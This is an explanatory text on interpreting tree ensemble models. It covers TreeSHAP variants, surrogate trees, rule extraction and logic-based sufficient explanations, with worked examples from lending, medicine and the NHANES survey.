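A feature that matters greatly to a few people can have the same average as one that matters slightly to everyone, so Lundberg and colleagues proposed plotting one dot per person instead. They tried this on NHANES I, a national health survey that the US government ran in the early 1970s, with later records of who had died. They trained an XGBoost survival model on 14 features from 9,932 people who had basic blood test results and up to 20 years of follow-up. The model used 7,000 trees of depth 3 and a learning rate of 0.001, and its output rises with the risk of death.

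Age was the strongest risk factor. Systolic blood pressure had little effect on most people's predictions but a large effect on a minority with high readings. Many features were similarly lopsided, with extreme values that could raise the predicted risk a great deal but no values that could lower it nearly as much. A bar chart of average scores would not have shown these patterns.

Plotting each person's blood pressure against its SHAP value showed a rising curve with a wide vertical spread, so the same reading raised the predicted risk more for some people than for others. Most of the spread came from the interaction with age, as high blood pressure raised the predicted risk more for younger people than for older ones. Lundberg and colleagues suggest that high readings are less surprising in old age and that the complications may take years to become fatal. These explanations are guesses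 about biology, since the plot only describes what the model does. Another cause that accompanies high blood pressure in younger people would produce the same plot.

Lundberg and a larger team developed this into the best-known paper on the method, *From Local Explanations to Global Understanding with Explainable AI for Trees* (2020). It returns to mortality in the general US population and finds risk factors that are rare but have large effects, which a ranking by average importance tends to place low. It also looks for interactions between risk factors in chronic kidney disease and examines a model in use at a hospital. There, the team applied the same method to the model's errors to find which features were making its predictions worse over time.

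SHAP values can also be used to group people. Clustering rows by their raw features requires deciding how many years of age are equivalent to a thousand dollars of income. Clustering by SHAP values avoids this decision because they are all in the units of the model's output. On census data, the 2018 paper used this method to find groups of people for whom the model predicted high incomes for similar reasons. These groups accounted for more of the variation in the model's output than groups based on the Saabas method.

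### Two ways to fill in unknown features

TreeSHAP's original method, called path-dependent SHAP, uses branch counts to define f_x(S). The 2020 paper also describes interventional SHAP, which keeps the row's known features, copies the unknown ones from each row of a background dataset, and averages the model's outputs. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that the two methods give different attributions whenever features are correlated.

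The lender's tree, which predicts a default rate of 30% for a borrower with three late payments and an income of 60,000, shows why. Suppose that income and punctuality are correlated, with 30 of the 40 borrowers with few late payments earning 40,000 or more, compared with 10 of the 40 late payers. The table also includes a third definition, the conditional average, which is the average prediction for actual borrowers who have the same value of the known feature.

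| Default rate, % | Path-dependent | Interventional | Conditional average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing known | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Late payments known | 75 | 60 | 75 |
| Income known | 27.5 | 27.5 | 26.25 |
| Both known | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| SHAP value, late payments | +13.75 | +6.25 | +14.4 |
| SHAP value, income | −33.75 | −26.25 | −34.4 |

In all three, income helped this borrower and late payments hurt, but the sizes differ, and the interventional value for late payments is less than half the path-dependent one. Interventional SHAP combines the borrower's three late payments with typical incomes, half of which are 40,000 or more. Few late payers earn that much, so its estimate of 60% is too low for actual late payers, whose average is 75%.

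Path-dependent SHAP agrees with the conditional average when late payments are known, because the tree tests income only after separating out the late payers. When income is known, it agrees with interventional SHAP, because the tree tests late payments first, on everyone, so the order of the tests determines which definition it matches. *On Marginal Feature Attributions of Tree-Based Models* (Filom, Miroshnikov and colleagues, 2023) makes the general point that path-dependent values estimate neither the interventional nor the conditional values, even with unlimited data.

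Which definition to prefer depends on the question. Interventional values depend only on the model's outputs, and they give zero to a feature that the model never uses. Path-dependent SHAP also gives zero to a feature that no tree tests. Conditional values reflect the data as well, so credit limit could receive a nonzero value for a loan decision merely because it is associated with income, even if no tree tests it. But interventional SHAP, like permutation importance, evaluates the model on combinations of feature values that may never occur. That seems acceptable for explaining how the model computed a particular score, but it is harder to defend when the purpose is to learn about borrowers.

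Interventional SHAP also needs a background dataset. Reducing its sampling error requires more background rows, which increases the computation. Filom and colleagues note that the `shap` documentation recommends between 100 and 1,000 rows, and that the 2020 experiments used 200. Later algorithms need less computation. *From Decision Trees to Boolean Logic* (Nadel and Wettenstein, 2025) describes one that processes the background rows once in advance, so that with n rows to explain and m background rows, the computation grows with m + n instead of m × n.

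Path-dependent SHAP remains more widely used because it is more convenient. XGBoost's built-in SHAP function computes path-dependent values, while the `shap` package uses the interventional method when the user supplies a background dataset. Two analysts can therefore report different SHAP values for the same model.

Defenders can reply that the gap is often small. If the features are independent, path-dependent values are the same as interventional values computed on the training data. *Exact Shapley Values for Local and Model-True Explanations of Decision Tree Ensembles* (Campbell, Roder and colleagues, 2021) reports experiments in which the two gave nearly identical results relative to a third method that the paper proposes. Those experiments don't settle how large the gap becomes when many features are strongly correlated.

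### Two trees, one function

Because path-dependent values depend on the order of tests, two trees that always give the same output can receive different explanations. Filom and colleagues built such a pair with two features that range from −1 to 1. The output is 2.03 whenever the second feature is negative. Otherwise it is 1 if the first feature is negative and 2 if it is positive. One tree tests the second feature first, and tests the first feature only if the second is not negative. The other tests the first feature, then the second feature on both branches.

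The features are correlated. Both are negative in 33% of the rows and both positive in 39%. In 27%, only the first feature is negative, and in the remaining 1% only the second is. For the 27%, both trees output 1, compared with an average of 1.74. Applying the Shapley formula to that drop of 0.74 gives these values:

| Method | First feature | Second feature |
|---|---|---|
| Path-dependent, tree that tests the second feature first | −0.490 | −0.250 |
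| Path-dependent, tree that tests the first feature first | −0.287 | −0.453 |
| Interventional, either tree | −0.395 | −0.345 |

The two trees make the same predictions, but the Shapley values from one attribute two thirds of the drop to the first feature, while those from the other attribute most of it to the second. The calculations differ when only one feature is known. For example, when the first feature is known, one calculation averages over the second feature's values in all rows, and the other averages only over rows where the first feature is negative.

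This matters especially to lenders. Filom and colleagues, who worked at the American card company Discover, point out that the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires a lender to tell a rejected applicant the main factors in the decision. The lender's explanation is a poor one if those factors depend on how the software arranged its tests.

Although training picks only one of the two trees, a slightly different sample could produce the other, because Filom and colleagues chose numbers for which the two first splits leave almost the same impurity. Retraining can change an explanation in other ways too. The problem may matter less in real models, which have hundreds of trees. If some of them test one feature first and some the other, adding them up should bring the two explanations closer together. The example proves that the problem can occur with single trees, but it doesn't show how often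 it occurs in an ensemble. For a legal notice, it is probably still enough reason to use interventional values, which cannot differ between the two trees.

### Credit for tests the row never reached

The borrower with no late payments and an income of 60,000 got −11.25 points for income, although the tree never tested that borrower's income. Campbell and colleagues consider this a mistake if the aim is to explain how the model reached this prediction. They propose that a feature the model did not use for a given row should get zero for that row, a condition that neither form of SHAP meets.

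Their alternative, called Eject, follows the row's path and stops at the first test on an unknown feature, returning the average training output at that point. For the same borrower, it gives the full −25 points to late payments and nothing to income. It also limits the calculation to the features on one path, so its speed is competitive with TreeSHAP's.

The difference can be large. Campbell and colleagues trained a forest of 10,000 trees on the activity of 12,770 genes in 295 breast cancer patients to predict whether the disease would return within two years. Genes that played no part in a patient's prediction sometimes had TreeSHAP values as large as the average for all genes. With an XGBoost model on the same kind of data, TreeSHAP attributed one patient's prediction mainly to a gene that Eject assigned very little importance. Two genes that Eject ranked highly had TreeSHAP values of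 the opposite sign to their Eject values.

Campbell and colleagues also went back to the NHANES I survey, training an XGBoost model of 10-year survival on 500 people and testing it on 659. For some patients, TreeSHAP's value for age was about 50% larger than Eject's. Across the whole group, TreeSHAP's values showed a trend of lower risk with higher pulse pressure (the gap between the two blood pressure readings), which was much less clear in Eject's. The kind of population pattern that made the mortality study attractive therefore depends partly on credit from branches that individual patients never reached. Campbell and colleagues similarly conclude that TreeSHAP leans towards describing the data and Eject towards describing the model.

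TreeSHAP has a good defense here. An income of 60,000 does bear on the prediction, because it would keep the predicted default rate at 30% or less even if the payment record were unknown. Whether the tree tests income depends on the arbitrary order of its splits. Eject is more sensitive to that order. On Model A it gives 40 points to fever and 20 to cough, although swapping the two symptoms would not change the function. Filom and colleagues found that Eject, too, can give different explanations for trees with identical outputs. Researchers who use formal logic raise a separate objection, that Shapley values can credit features that have no bearing on the decision.

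### Comparison with LIME and other local methods

Outside the Shapley family, the best-known local method is LIME. It makes many slightly altered copies of a row, runs the model on them, and fits a small linear model to the outputs, giving more weight to copies close to the original. The linear model's coefficients are the explanation. LIME works for any model, but the copies are random, so the explanation can vary between runs on the same row. TreeSHAP computes its values exactly, so it doesn't have this variation.

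Lundberg and colleagues compared several attribution methods, though not LIME, on an XGBoost model that scored the sentiment of 2,928 tweets about airlines from the words they contained. For each tweet, they took the feature that each method rated most negative, replaced its value with the value from another random tweet, and measured how far the score rose. SHAP values produced the largest total rise, ahead of the Saabas method, gain, split count and permutation importance. The test suits SHAP because drawing replacement values at random is close to how interventional SHAP treats an unknown feature. The comparison with the Saabas method is fairer than the comparison with the other three, which are global scores and give the same feature for every tweet.

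Ayad, Bonnier and colleagues (2025) made a broader comparison on single trees and random forests in *Feature Importance Depends on Properties of the Data*. They tested TreeSHAP, two general-purpose estimators of Shapley values (Kernel SHAP and Sampling SHAP), LIME, a related local surrogate method, and Tree Interpreter, which divides a prediction along the path much as Saabas did. They generated 24 artificial datasets with two features each and 1,000 rows. The class depended on both features together in half of the datasets and was the opposite of the first feature in the other half. They varied the correlation between the features and flipped none, a quarter or half of the labels.

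On average, none of the methods matched the importance scores that Ayad and colleagues had set as correct. LIME and the local surrogates gave the two features similar credit even where only the first mattered. Noise in the labels affected Tree Interpreter most. The three SHAP methods agreed closely, but their explanations were the furthest from the correct scores.

That last result is weaker evidence against TreeSHAP than it seems. Where the class depended only on the first feature, Ayad and colleagues set the second feature's correct importance equal to its correlation with the first. A tree trained on such data without noise splits only on the first feature, so a faithful explanation of that tree gives the second feature zero importance and is scored as wrong. In the eight datasets with half the labels flipped, the labels were random, so there was nothing to learn or explain. The experiment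 is better evidence against LIME, because LIME credits useless features, which is a fault when the aim is to explain the model.

They also used random forests trained on four real datasets, for which no correct scores exist. On the German credit data, which has 23 features, only six of LIME's ten most important features were also in the SHAP methods' top ten. Two lists of ten drawn at random from 23 would share four or five on average. On the census data, the top ten lists overlapped by at least 90% for every pair of methods, but any two lists of ten must share at least nine there because the data has only 11 features.

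The SHAP methods were the most stable, or tied for most stable, on three of the four datasets, and LIME was the most stable on German credit. Stability here means that similar rows get similar explanations while the model stays the same. Ayad and colleagues advise against LIME and local surrogates when a table contains irrelevant features, and against Tree Interpreter when the labels are noisy. Among the SHAP methods, they recommend the tree-based or sampling versions, mainly because they are faster. LIME and TreeSHAP could give noticeably different reasons for the same forest's decision about an applicant in the German credit data.

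## Small surrogate trees built on shared groups of features

For the borrower with no late payments and an income of 60,000, TreeSHAP gave income a value of −11.25 points. The negative value means that income lowered the predicted risk, but we can't tell from it how far income would have to fall before the prediction changed. The lender's tree shows that the cut-off is 40,000 and that it matters only for people with two or more late payments.

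*Combining SHAP-driven Co-clustering and Shallow Decision Trees to Explain XGBoost* (Pensa, Crombach and colleagues, 2025) argues that people understand if-then rules better than feature scores. Each path through a decision tree is such a rule, with a range for each feature. The paper gives the example of a car insurer whose customers suspect its risk model of discriminating against a protected group. A feature ranking can show the insurer that age matters, but the insurer needs rules to find out which ages the model penalizes, and in combination with what. Nobody can read all the rules in the ensemble, so this approach requires a second, smaller model.

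### Fidelity and size

A surrogate is a simpler model that someone trains to reproduce the ensemble's predictions. The usual procedure is to run the ensemble on the training rows, set the true labels aside, and fit a small tree to the ensemble's answers. For an ensemble F and a surrogate g, fidelity is the share of N test rows on which the two predict the same class:

$$\text{Fidelity} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\big[g(x_i) = F(x_i)\big]$$

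A surrogate can have perfect fidelity to a bad ensemble. It can also have high fidelity and explain nothing. If the ensemble predicts "will repay" for 90% of applicants, a surrogate that always predicts "will repay" has a fidelity of 90%.

Researchers measure a tree's comprehensibility by its number of leaves, its depth, the number of different features it uses, or its average path length, which is the average number of tests a row passes through before it reaches a leaf. These measures are proxies for a reader's understanding, and they compare poorly across types of model. *Interpreting Random Forests* (Mairhöfer, Krause and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 ways of turning a forest into something readable. One of them, GUIDE, fits a tree with a regression equation in each leaf. It often made no splits, so its measured complexity was zero even though the reader still had an equation to interpret.

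A single small tree can rarely represent everything that hundreds of trees do, so Pensa and colleagues fit several small trees, each for a group of rows that the ensemble treats similarly.

### Grouping rows and features together

The method starts from the SHAP values of the training rows. For each row u and feature v, it takes the largest absolute SHAP value over all the classes, then divides by the largest such number in the row:

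$$s_{uv} = \frac{\max_h |\phi_v^h(u)|}{\max_{v'} \max_h |\phi_{v'}^h(u)|}$$

The most influential feature in each row therefore scores 1. Because the scores have no sign, an applicant refused for a low income and one accepted for a high income can land in the same group, and that group's tree then has two outcomes to separate.

Suppose the result for four borrowers is this (the numbers are invented):

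| Borrower | Late payments | Debt | Income | Years in job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| B | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| C | 0.0 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| D | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.6 |

Late payments and debt drive the predictions for A and B, while income and years in the job drive those for C and D. To find such blocks, the method uses co-clustering, which groups the rows and the columns at the same time, so that each group of rows goes with a shared feature group. It judges a grouping by τ, a measure of association that the statisticians Leo Goodman and William Kruskal proposed in 1954. Let p_ij be the share of the table's total that falls in row group i and column group j, and let p_i and p_j be the shares of the whole row group and the whole column group. Then

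$$\tau = \frac{\sum_i \sum_j p_{ij}^2/p_j - \sum_i p_i^2}{1 - \sum_i p_i^2}$$

τ is the proportion by which errors in guessing the row group fall once the column group is known. In the table, the two blocks with high values each hold 3.4 of the total of 8, a share of 0.425, and the other two each hold 0.6, a share of 0.075. Every row group and column group has a share of 0.5, so the sum of p_ij²/p_j is 0.745 and τ = (0.745 − 0.5)/0.5 = 0.49. Pairing late payments with income, and debt with years in the job, would give a τ of about 0.003, so the algorithm would reject that grouping.

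The algorithm maximizes only the numerator of τ, because optimizing τ itself takes too much computation and has other drawbacks. It does this both for guessing rows from columns and for guessing columns from rows. It also chooses the number of groups, up to a generous limit. The result depends on a random start, so Pensa and colleagues ran it 30 times and kept the best grouping.

Next, the method chooses features for each group's tree. It keeps a feature if its average score in that group of rows is at least the average of its block. For A and B, the block of late payments and debt averages 0.85, so the method keeps late payments, which average 1.0, and drops debt, which averages 0.7. Income averages 0.2 in a block that averages 0.15, so it stays. Because the rule compares each feature only with others in its own column group, it keeps income and drops debt, which is much more influential.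 Dropping debt does little harm if it mostly repeats the information in late payments, but the rule does not check whether it does.

Finally, the method trains a shallow tree for each group on the group's rows and chosen features, with XGBoost's predictions as the targets. For a new applicant, it computes the SHAP values, finds the group with the most similar profile and uses the applicant's path through that group's tree as the explanation. If the tree and XGBoost predict different classes, it discards the path and shows the raw SHAP values.

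### Results on 20 datasets

Pensa and colleagues tested the method on 20 public datasets with 178 to 47,621 rows, training on 70% of each and measuring fidelity and path length on the rest. They compared it with MaSDT and XGBTA. MaSDT groups similar rows into small clusters and fits a shallow tree to each, without using the ensemble's internal structure. XGBTA, which Sagi and Rokach (2021) introduced in *Approximating XGBoost with an interpretable decision tree*, prunes the ensemble, extracts a set of rules from what remains and builds one tree from them. The averages below are calculated from the published results for each dataset.

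| | Co-clustering | XGBTA | MaSDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average fidelity | 91.1% | 89.8% | 88.4% |
| Average path length | 2.5 | 7.1 | 2.7 |
| Average number of trees | 4.1 | 1 | 7.25 |
| Time on the census data | 17 minutes | Over 53 hours | 2 seconds to 3 minutes |

Co-clustering's clear advantage is size, as it matched XGBTA's fidelity with paths about a third as long. Its lead in fidelity was statistically significant over MaSDT but not over XGBTA. Some differences on single datasets are tiny. On the wine data, the gap between 98.1% and 96.3% is one bottle out of 54. On the census data, the largest dataset, XGBTA had higher fidelity (96.0% against 93.9%) but needed ten tests per person, compared with about three for co-clustering.

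The census result deserves some caution because the experiment treated income as having four classes, although the data record only whether a person earns more than $50,000. The extra classes probably come from a stray full stop after the labels in part of the file. If so, XGBoost was trained partly to predict whether a label had a full stop, and the surrogates learned to copy it. XGBoost's accuracy on this task was only 59%.

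Fidelity was lowest, at 62%, on the heart disease data, which has five classes and on which XGBoost was only 57% accurate. The method would fall back on raw SHAP values for more than a third of these patients.

Path length also doesn't count the first step, in which the method assigns the row to a group by comparing SHAP profiles. This step has no if-then rule that a reader could follow. On the image segmentation data, the average path had 0.9 tests, so some rows must have reached a tree with no tests. The group assignment alone determined the class of those rows, so a reader would have no condition to check. The experiments had no human participants, so it is still unknown whether people find four trees and a group assignment easier to follow than one deeper tree.

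*Explaining Random Forest and XGBoost with Shallow Decision Trees* (2025), by the same four researchers, extends the method to random forests. It again reports competitive fidelity and higher comprehensibility than other recent methods.

### One tree that copies the forest exactly

A surrogate does not have to be approximate. Vidal, Pacheco and Schiffer (2020), in *Born-Again Tree Ensembles*, build the smallest single tree that gives the same class as the forest for every possible input. The cut points of all the trees divide the space of inputs into boxes, or cells, and the forest's prediction cannot change inside a cell. The task is then to separate cells of different classes with as few tests as possible. If Φ(R) is the smallest depth that suffices for a region R, then Φ(R) is 0 when all its cells have the same class, and otherwise

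$$\Phi(R) = \min_{\text{splits}} \big[1 + \max\big(\Phi(R_{\text{left}}),\, \Phi(R_{\text{right}})\big)\big]$$

The algorithm solves small regions, stores the answers and reuses them for larger ones. The obstacle is the number of cells, since ten cut points on each of eight features already produce 11⁸ cells, or about 214 million. Vidal and colleagues proved that the problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case in reasonable time. Even checking that a given tree matches a given forest is also NP-hard.

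The experiments used very small forests, with ten trees of depth 3, on six datasets. The forests had 51 leaves on average. The exact trees of minimum depth averaged 567 leaves, and the one for a breast cancer dataset had 2,279. Minimizing the number of leaves instead of the depth reduced the average to 227, but the tree was smaller than its forest on only three of the six datasets.

Most of the extra leaves cover inputs that never occur. When Vidal and colleagues removed every split that had no training rows on one side, the average tree shrank to 33 leaves and accuracy fell only from 80.4% to 80.3%. The pruned tree still matches the forest on the training rows, but no longer on every input. In principle, a single tree can match a small forest on every input, but XGBoost's default settings can produce ensembles more than a hundred times as large as these forests.

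### Rules and summary trees

Rule extraction keeps only parts of the forest. inTrees turns every path from root to leaf into a rule, removes conditions that add nothing, and picks rules one at a time by lowest error, breaking ties in favor of rules that cover more rows and have fewer conditions. The rules form an ordered list, and a row gets the class of the first rule it matches. SIRUS grows its own forest, restricting cut points to a few quantiles so that the same rule can appear in many trees. It then keeps the frequent rules and adds up their weighted outputs.

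In Mairhöfer and colleagues' comparison on 39 classification datasets, inTrees had the best average rank both for agreeing with the forest and for predicting the true class. This is a little surprising, since inTrees labels its rules with the observed outcomes rather than the forest's predictions. An ordinary tree trained on the forest's predictions ranked close behind and ran much faster than most of the other methods. The study did not include the co-clustering method, and its forests did not split small nodes, so a forest with fully grown trees may be harder to imitate. In January 2026, the main R package archive removed both inTrees and SIRUS because of unresolved faults.

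Other methods summarize the forest in a single tree. *E2Tree* (Gnasso, 2025) counts how often each pair of rows ends up in the same leaf across the forest, then grows one tree that keeps such rows together. Gnasso applied it to depression risk in Italy and acknowledges that it works only for random forests, adds little when features barely interact, and needs a number for every pair of rows, which for the census data would be over a billion. Helmholtz AI maintains a related package, Forest-Guided Clustering, which also uses the forest to group rows and is meant to handle correlated features.

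One summary tree may miss patterns that only part of the forest contains. *Clustering-Based Artificial Tree Ensembles for Random Forest Approximation* (Kronziel, Wieder and colleagues, 2026) therefore clusters the trees instead of the rows. It groups 500 trees by the features they split on, giving more weight to splits near the root, and represents each group with either an existing tree or a new one built from the forest's splits. More representatives generally gave higher fidelity, and in simulations, grouping similar trees generally worked better than grouping them at random. On real data, ensembles of existing trees were usually more faithful, while ensembles of new trees were usually smaller. All of these tests were regression tasks. Predictions are also harder to follow than with co-clustering, because each one averages all the representatives, up to ten of them, instead of using a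 single tree.

In *Amélioration de l'interprétabilité des explications de SHAP*, Moranges and Guyet (2026) stay closer to Pensa and colleagues' idea. They combine SHAP values with subgroup discovery, a search for if-then conditions that pick out rows with an unusual share of one class. In a preliminary study on four medical datasets, the explanations of single predictions had a fidelity of over 90% for two-class models.

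### Explaining by region

*Tackling the XAI Disagreement Problem with Regional Explanations* (Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues, 2024) uses a small tree to divide the data into regions. The analyst then explains the original ensemble separately in each region. The ensemble still makes every prediction, so there is no surrogate whose predictions could differ from it.

The regions are meant to remove interactions, which cause explanation methods to disagree. For the patient with both symptoms in Model A, the fever and cough tree, each symptom has a main effect of 20 and the interaction adds another 20. Partial dependence, which varies one feature and averages over the rest, gives fever only its main effect, 20. SHAP adds half the interaction and gives 30. A local version of permutation importance adds the whole interaction and gives 40. If a model has no interactions, all three methods agree.

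Laberge and colleagues choose tree splits that make the model as close as possible to a sum of single-feature effects within each region. In Model A, a split on fever is enough. Patients without a fever always get 0, and the output for patients with a fever depends only on cough. For a patient with both symptoms, all three methods then credit cough with 40 and fever with 0, because fever is now part of the region's definition. Splitting on cough would have worked equally well and reversed the credit, so the explanations agree but depend on an arbitrary choice of split.

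On six real datasets with random forests and boosted trees, using regions increased agreement among the three methods. The experiments used samples of 600 rows to limit memory use. Unlike co-clusters, the regions have readable boundaries, such as "two or more late payments", which anyone can check without computing SHAP values.

### When the surrogate and the ensemble disagree

Pensa and colleagues' trees have an average fidelity of 91%, so they predict a different class from XGBoost on about one test row in eleven. For such a row, the tree gives a clear reason for a decision that XGBoost did not make. These are probably often borderline cases, since an approximate decision boundary is wrong mostly near the original one. An applicant who was narrowly rejected has good reason to want an accurate explanation.

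Falling back on SHAP values keeps the false explanation from reaching the applicant, but only when the surrogate and the ensemble predict different classes. A surrogate can also predict the same class for a different reason. If income and credit limit rise together, it might split on credit limit and match an ensemble that uses only income. It would have high fidelity on existing applicants but would mislead an applicant who asked for a higher credit limit in order to qualify.

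Mairhöfer and colleagues found this gap between predictions and reasons in a simulated task where the class depended on two features jointly. A method called RuleFit matched the forest's predictions best but used very different features. They conclude that agreement in predictions cannot by itself justify reading a surrogate's decisions as the forest's. The problem also occurs with models other than trees. *Surrogate Modeling and Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Complex Systems* (2025) trained several surrogates on a simulation of residential segregation. The SHAP explanations fell into two groups depending on the surrogate, and the researchers judged that in most cases they described the surrogate rather than the simulation.

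One answer is to check the surrogate's fidelity before interpreting it. *Feature-Based Explainability of Transformer Scoring Models* (2026) uses a random forest to imitate a language model that grades writing, and presents the forest's SHAP values only after comparing its fidelity with that of the alternatives. This check is sensible, but it tests only outputs, so it cannot detect the credit limit problem.

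Co-clustering handles this problem better than most surrogates because each tree may use only features that influence the ensemble's predictions for that group, according to their SHAP values. A feature that no tree in the ensemble tests has a path-dependent SHAP value of zero everywhere, so it can never enter the surrogate. This would exclude credit limit in the example above. If the ensemble used credit limit occasionally, however, the feature could still enter the surrogate tree, which might then rely on it far more than the ensemble does.

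Another option is to let the readable part make the decision. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), a survey, describes hybrid models in which a set of rules decides some cases and a complex model decides the rest. When the rules decide a case, they are the true reason for the decision. The share of cases they decide is then worth reporting, much like fidelity, and the remaining cases still need another kind of explanation.

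### If the SHAP values change

The groups are only as stable as the SHAP values behind them, and retraining the ensemble can shift those values, especially among correlated features. Suppose retraining swaps the scores of late payments and debt for borrowers A and B. Both features belong to the same column group, so the block totals, the groups and τ stay the same. But debt now passes the selection rule and late payments fail it, so the tree for A and B uses different features and gives different reasons. If attribution instead moves between features in different column groups, such as from late payments to income, a borrower may change groups.

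The type of model also affects how SHAP values cluster. *A comparative analysis of machine learning models in SHAP analysis* (2026) describes how the SHAP values of a single decision tree form many sparse clusters, one for each leaf, while those of XGBoost form larger and more cohesive ones. The paper gives this as a reason to use XGBoost for finding subgroups. It also means that some of the grouping comes from the model and not from the people in the table.

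Pensa and colleagues restarted the co-clustering 30 times to account for its random start, using the same SHAP values each time. Their XGBoost experiments measured fidelity, size and running time, but did not test whether the groups stay the same when the model is retrained. Even if they do, the shallow trees could change.

*SHAP-Based Supervised Clustering for Sample Classification and the Generalized Waterfall Plot* (2025) computes each row's SHAP values from a model trained on other rows, repeats this with new random divisions of the data, and averages the results before clustering. The averages should be steadier than the values from any one model, but they describe a collection of models, none of which is the one in use. That suits a researcher looking for subgroups of patients, but a lender explaining a refusal needs the SHAP values of the model used for that decision.

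## Explanations with a logical guarantee

A surrogate tree can give a reason that the ensemble never used, and SHAP values depend on how the method fills in unknown features. Researchers who work with formal logic want explanations that a computer can prove correct for the ensemble itself. The exact single tree of Vidal and colleagues meets that standard but has to cover every possible input. The logical approach explains one prediction at a time by looking for a few of the person's feature values that guarantee the prediction, whatever the other values are.

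### Sufficient reasons

A sufficient reason, or abductive explanation, is a minimal set of features whose values guarantee the predicted class. Let v be the row to explain and c the class that the classifier κ predicts for it. A set X of features is sufficient if, for every possible row x,

$$\Big[\bigwedge_{i \in X} (x_i = v_i)\Big] \rightarrow \kappa(x) = c$$

In words, the model assigns the same class as v to any row that has the same values as v on the features in X. "Minimal" means that dropping any single feature from X breaks the guarantee. A minimal reason is not necessarily the shortest, since the same prediction may have another reason with fewer features.

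Suppose a clinic uses Model A, the fever and cough tree, and treats anyone with an output above 50. A patient with both symptoms has an output of 80, and losing either symptom would reduce it to 0, so the only sufficient reason is fever and cough together. A patient with neither symptom has two sufficient reasons, the absence of fever and the absence of a cough, because each guarantees an output of 0. The clinic could truthfully give either one as the reason for not treating the patient.

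A contrastive explanation is a minimal set of features that could change the prediction if their values varied while the rest stayed fixed. For the patient with both symptoms, fever is one such set and cough is another. For the patient with neither, the only such set contains both. Every sufficient reason shares at least one feature with every contrastive explanation, and algorithms use this to find one kind from the other. A rejected loan applicant would probably find a contrastive explanation more useful, because it shows which features would have to change.

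*Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) argues that decision trees, though easy to read, also need explaining because they can apply redundant tests. For a borrower with three late payments and an income of 60,000, the lender's tree tests both features and predicts a default rate of 30%. But the tree never predicts a rate above 30% at that income, so with a cut-off of 50%, income alone is the sufficient reason and the late-payment test is redundant.

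The guarantee covers the predicted class but not the probability. The same borrower's late payments appear in no sufficient reason, even though they raise the predicted probability of default from 25% to 30%, which matters to a lender that sets interest rates by risk. *Beyond Explaining Predictions* (2026) extends the approach from the predicted class to the model's confidence.

### Turning a forest into a logic problem

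To prove that a set of features is sufficient, a program must rule out every counterexample, meaning a possible row that matches the explained row on those features but gets a different class. Checking every possible row is impractical, so Izza and Marques-Silva (2021), in *On Explaining Random Forests with SAT*, use a SAT solver. This is a program that takes a list of logical conditions on true/false variables and either finds values that satisfy all of them or proves that none exist.

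A forest's prediction cannot change between neighbouring cut points, so a numerical feature needs only one true/false variable per interval. Each path through a tree then becomes a rule, such as "if the patient has blocked arteries and chest pain, tree 1 votes yes". The final condition is that the other class wins the vote.

Izza and Marques-Silva use a forest of three small trees that predicts heart disease:

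- Tree 1 votes yes only if the patient has both blocked arteries and chest pain.
- Tree 2 votes yes only if the patient has poor circulation and weighs more than 75.
- Tree 3 votes yes for patients with good circulation if they have blocked arteries, and for patients with poor circulation if they have chest pain.

For a patient with blocked arteries, poor circulation, chest pain and a weight of 70, the three trees vote yes, no and yes, so the forest predicts heart disease. The deletion algorithm starts with all four features fixed and releases them one at a time. After each release, the solver searches for a patient who has the same values for the features still fixed but gets at least two no votes.

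| Feature released | Counterexample | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked arteries | Without blocked arteries, trees 1 and 2 vote no | Keep |
| Circulation | None | Drop |
| Chest pain | Without chest pain and with poor circulation, all three trees vote no | Keep |
| Weight | None | Drop |

The sufficient reason is blocked arteries and chest pain. The algorithm needs only one search per feature, but its result can depend on the order in which it releases the features. For example, for the patient with no symptoms in Model A, the reason is the absence of a cough if the algorithm releases fever first, and the absence of fever if it releases cough first.

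This encoding fits the majority vote of Breiman's original forests. Scikit-learn averages probabilities instead, so Izza and Marques-Silva had to change its code before running their experiments. Izza, Ignatiev and colleagues (2026) cover majority votes, averaged probabilities and boosted trees with one framework in *Rigorous Explanations for Tree Ensembles*. They also put two copies of a forest into one formula to search for two people who differ only in protected features, such as sex, and get different predictions. If the solver finds no such pair, the forest provably never changes its prediction because of sex alone, although it could still use a feature correlated with sex.

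### Boosted trees

An XGBoost model adds up leaf values, and this sum is awkward to express in pure logic. An earlier method did the arithmetic directly and was slow. In *Using MaxSAT for Efficient Explanations of Tree Ensembles*, Ignatiev, Izza and colleagues treat the sum as something to maximize. A MaxSAT solver must satisfy some conditions, here the tree paths, and satisfies others so as to maximize their total weight. The leaf values supply the weights, and the solver looks for the row that gives a rival class the largest lead over the predicted class. If that lead is negative, no counterexample exists.

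Their example is a model with six trees, two for each of three species of iris. For a flower with petals 1.4 cm long, the two setosa trees add up to 0.723, the highest of the three scores. If only the petal length is known, the setosa score stays at 0.723, because the setosa trees test nothing else. The virginica score stays at −0.416, and the versicolor score can reach at most 0.641. The setosa score is still the highest by at least 0.082, so petal length alone is a sufficient reason. It is also the only one. The model would predict virginica if the petals were 5 cm long and the flower's other measurements stayed the same, so every sufficient reason must include petal length.

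Only the sign of the maximum matters, so the solver often does not need to find its exact value. Ignatiev and colleagues stop each search as soon as the sign is certain, and they reuse what the solver derived in earlier searches for the same row.

*Reliable XAI Explanations in Sudden Cardiac Death Prediction for Chagas Cardiomyopathy* (2026) computes logic-based explanations for an XGBoost model that predicts sudden death in people with a heart disease caused by a parasite.

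### Difficulty, speed and length

Izza and Marques-Silva proved that deciding whether a given set of features is a sufficient reason for a forest is D<sup>P</sup>-complete. It requires proving that the set has no counterexample and that removing any one feature allows a counterexample. No known algorithm can do this quickly for every forest. Izza and colleagues show that the same holds for boosted trees, but the problem is easy for a single tree.

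The solvers are often fast in practice. Izza and Marques-Silva tested forests of 100 trees, with depths from 3 to 8, on 32 datasets. On an ordinary laptop, the average time per explanation was under a second for all but three datasets. Their method was faster than Anchor on 96% of the rows. Anchor is a widely used tool that tests altered copies of a row to find a short rule under which the prediction almost always stays the same, but it gives no logical guarantee.

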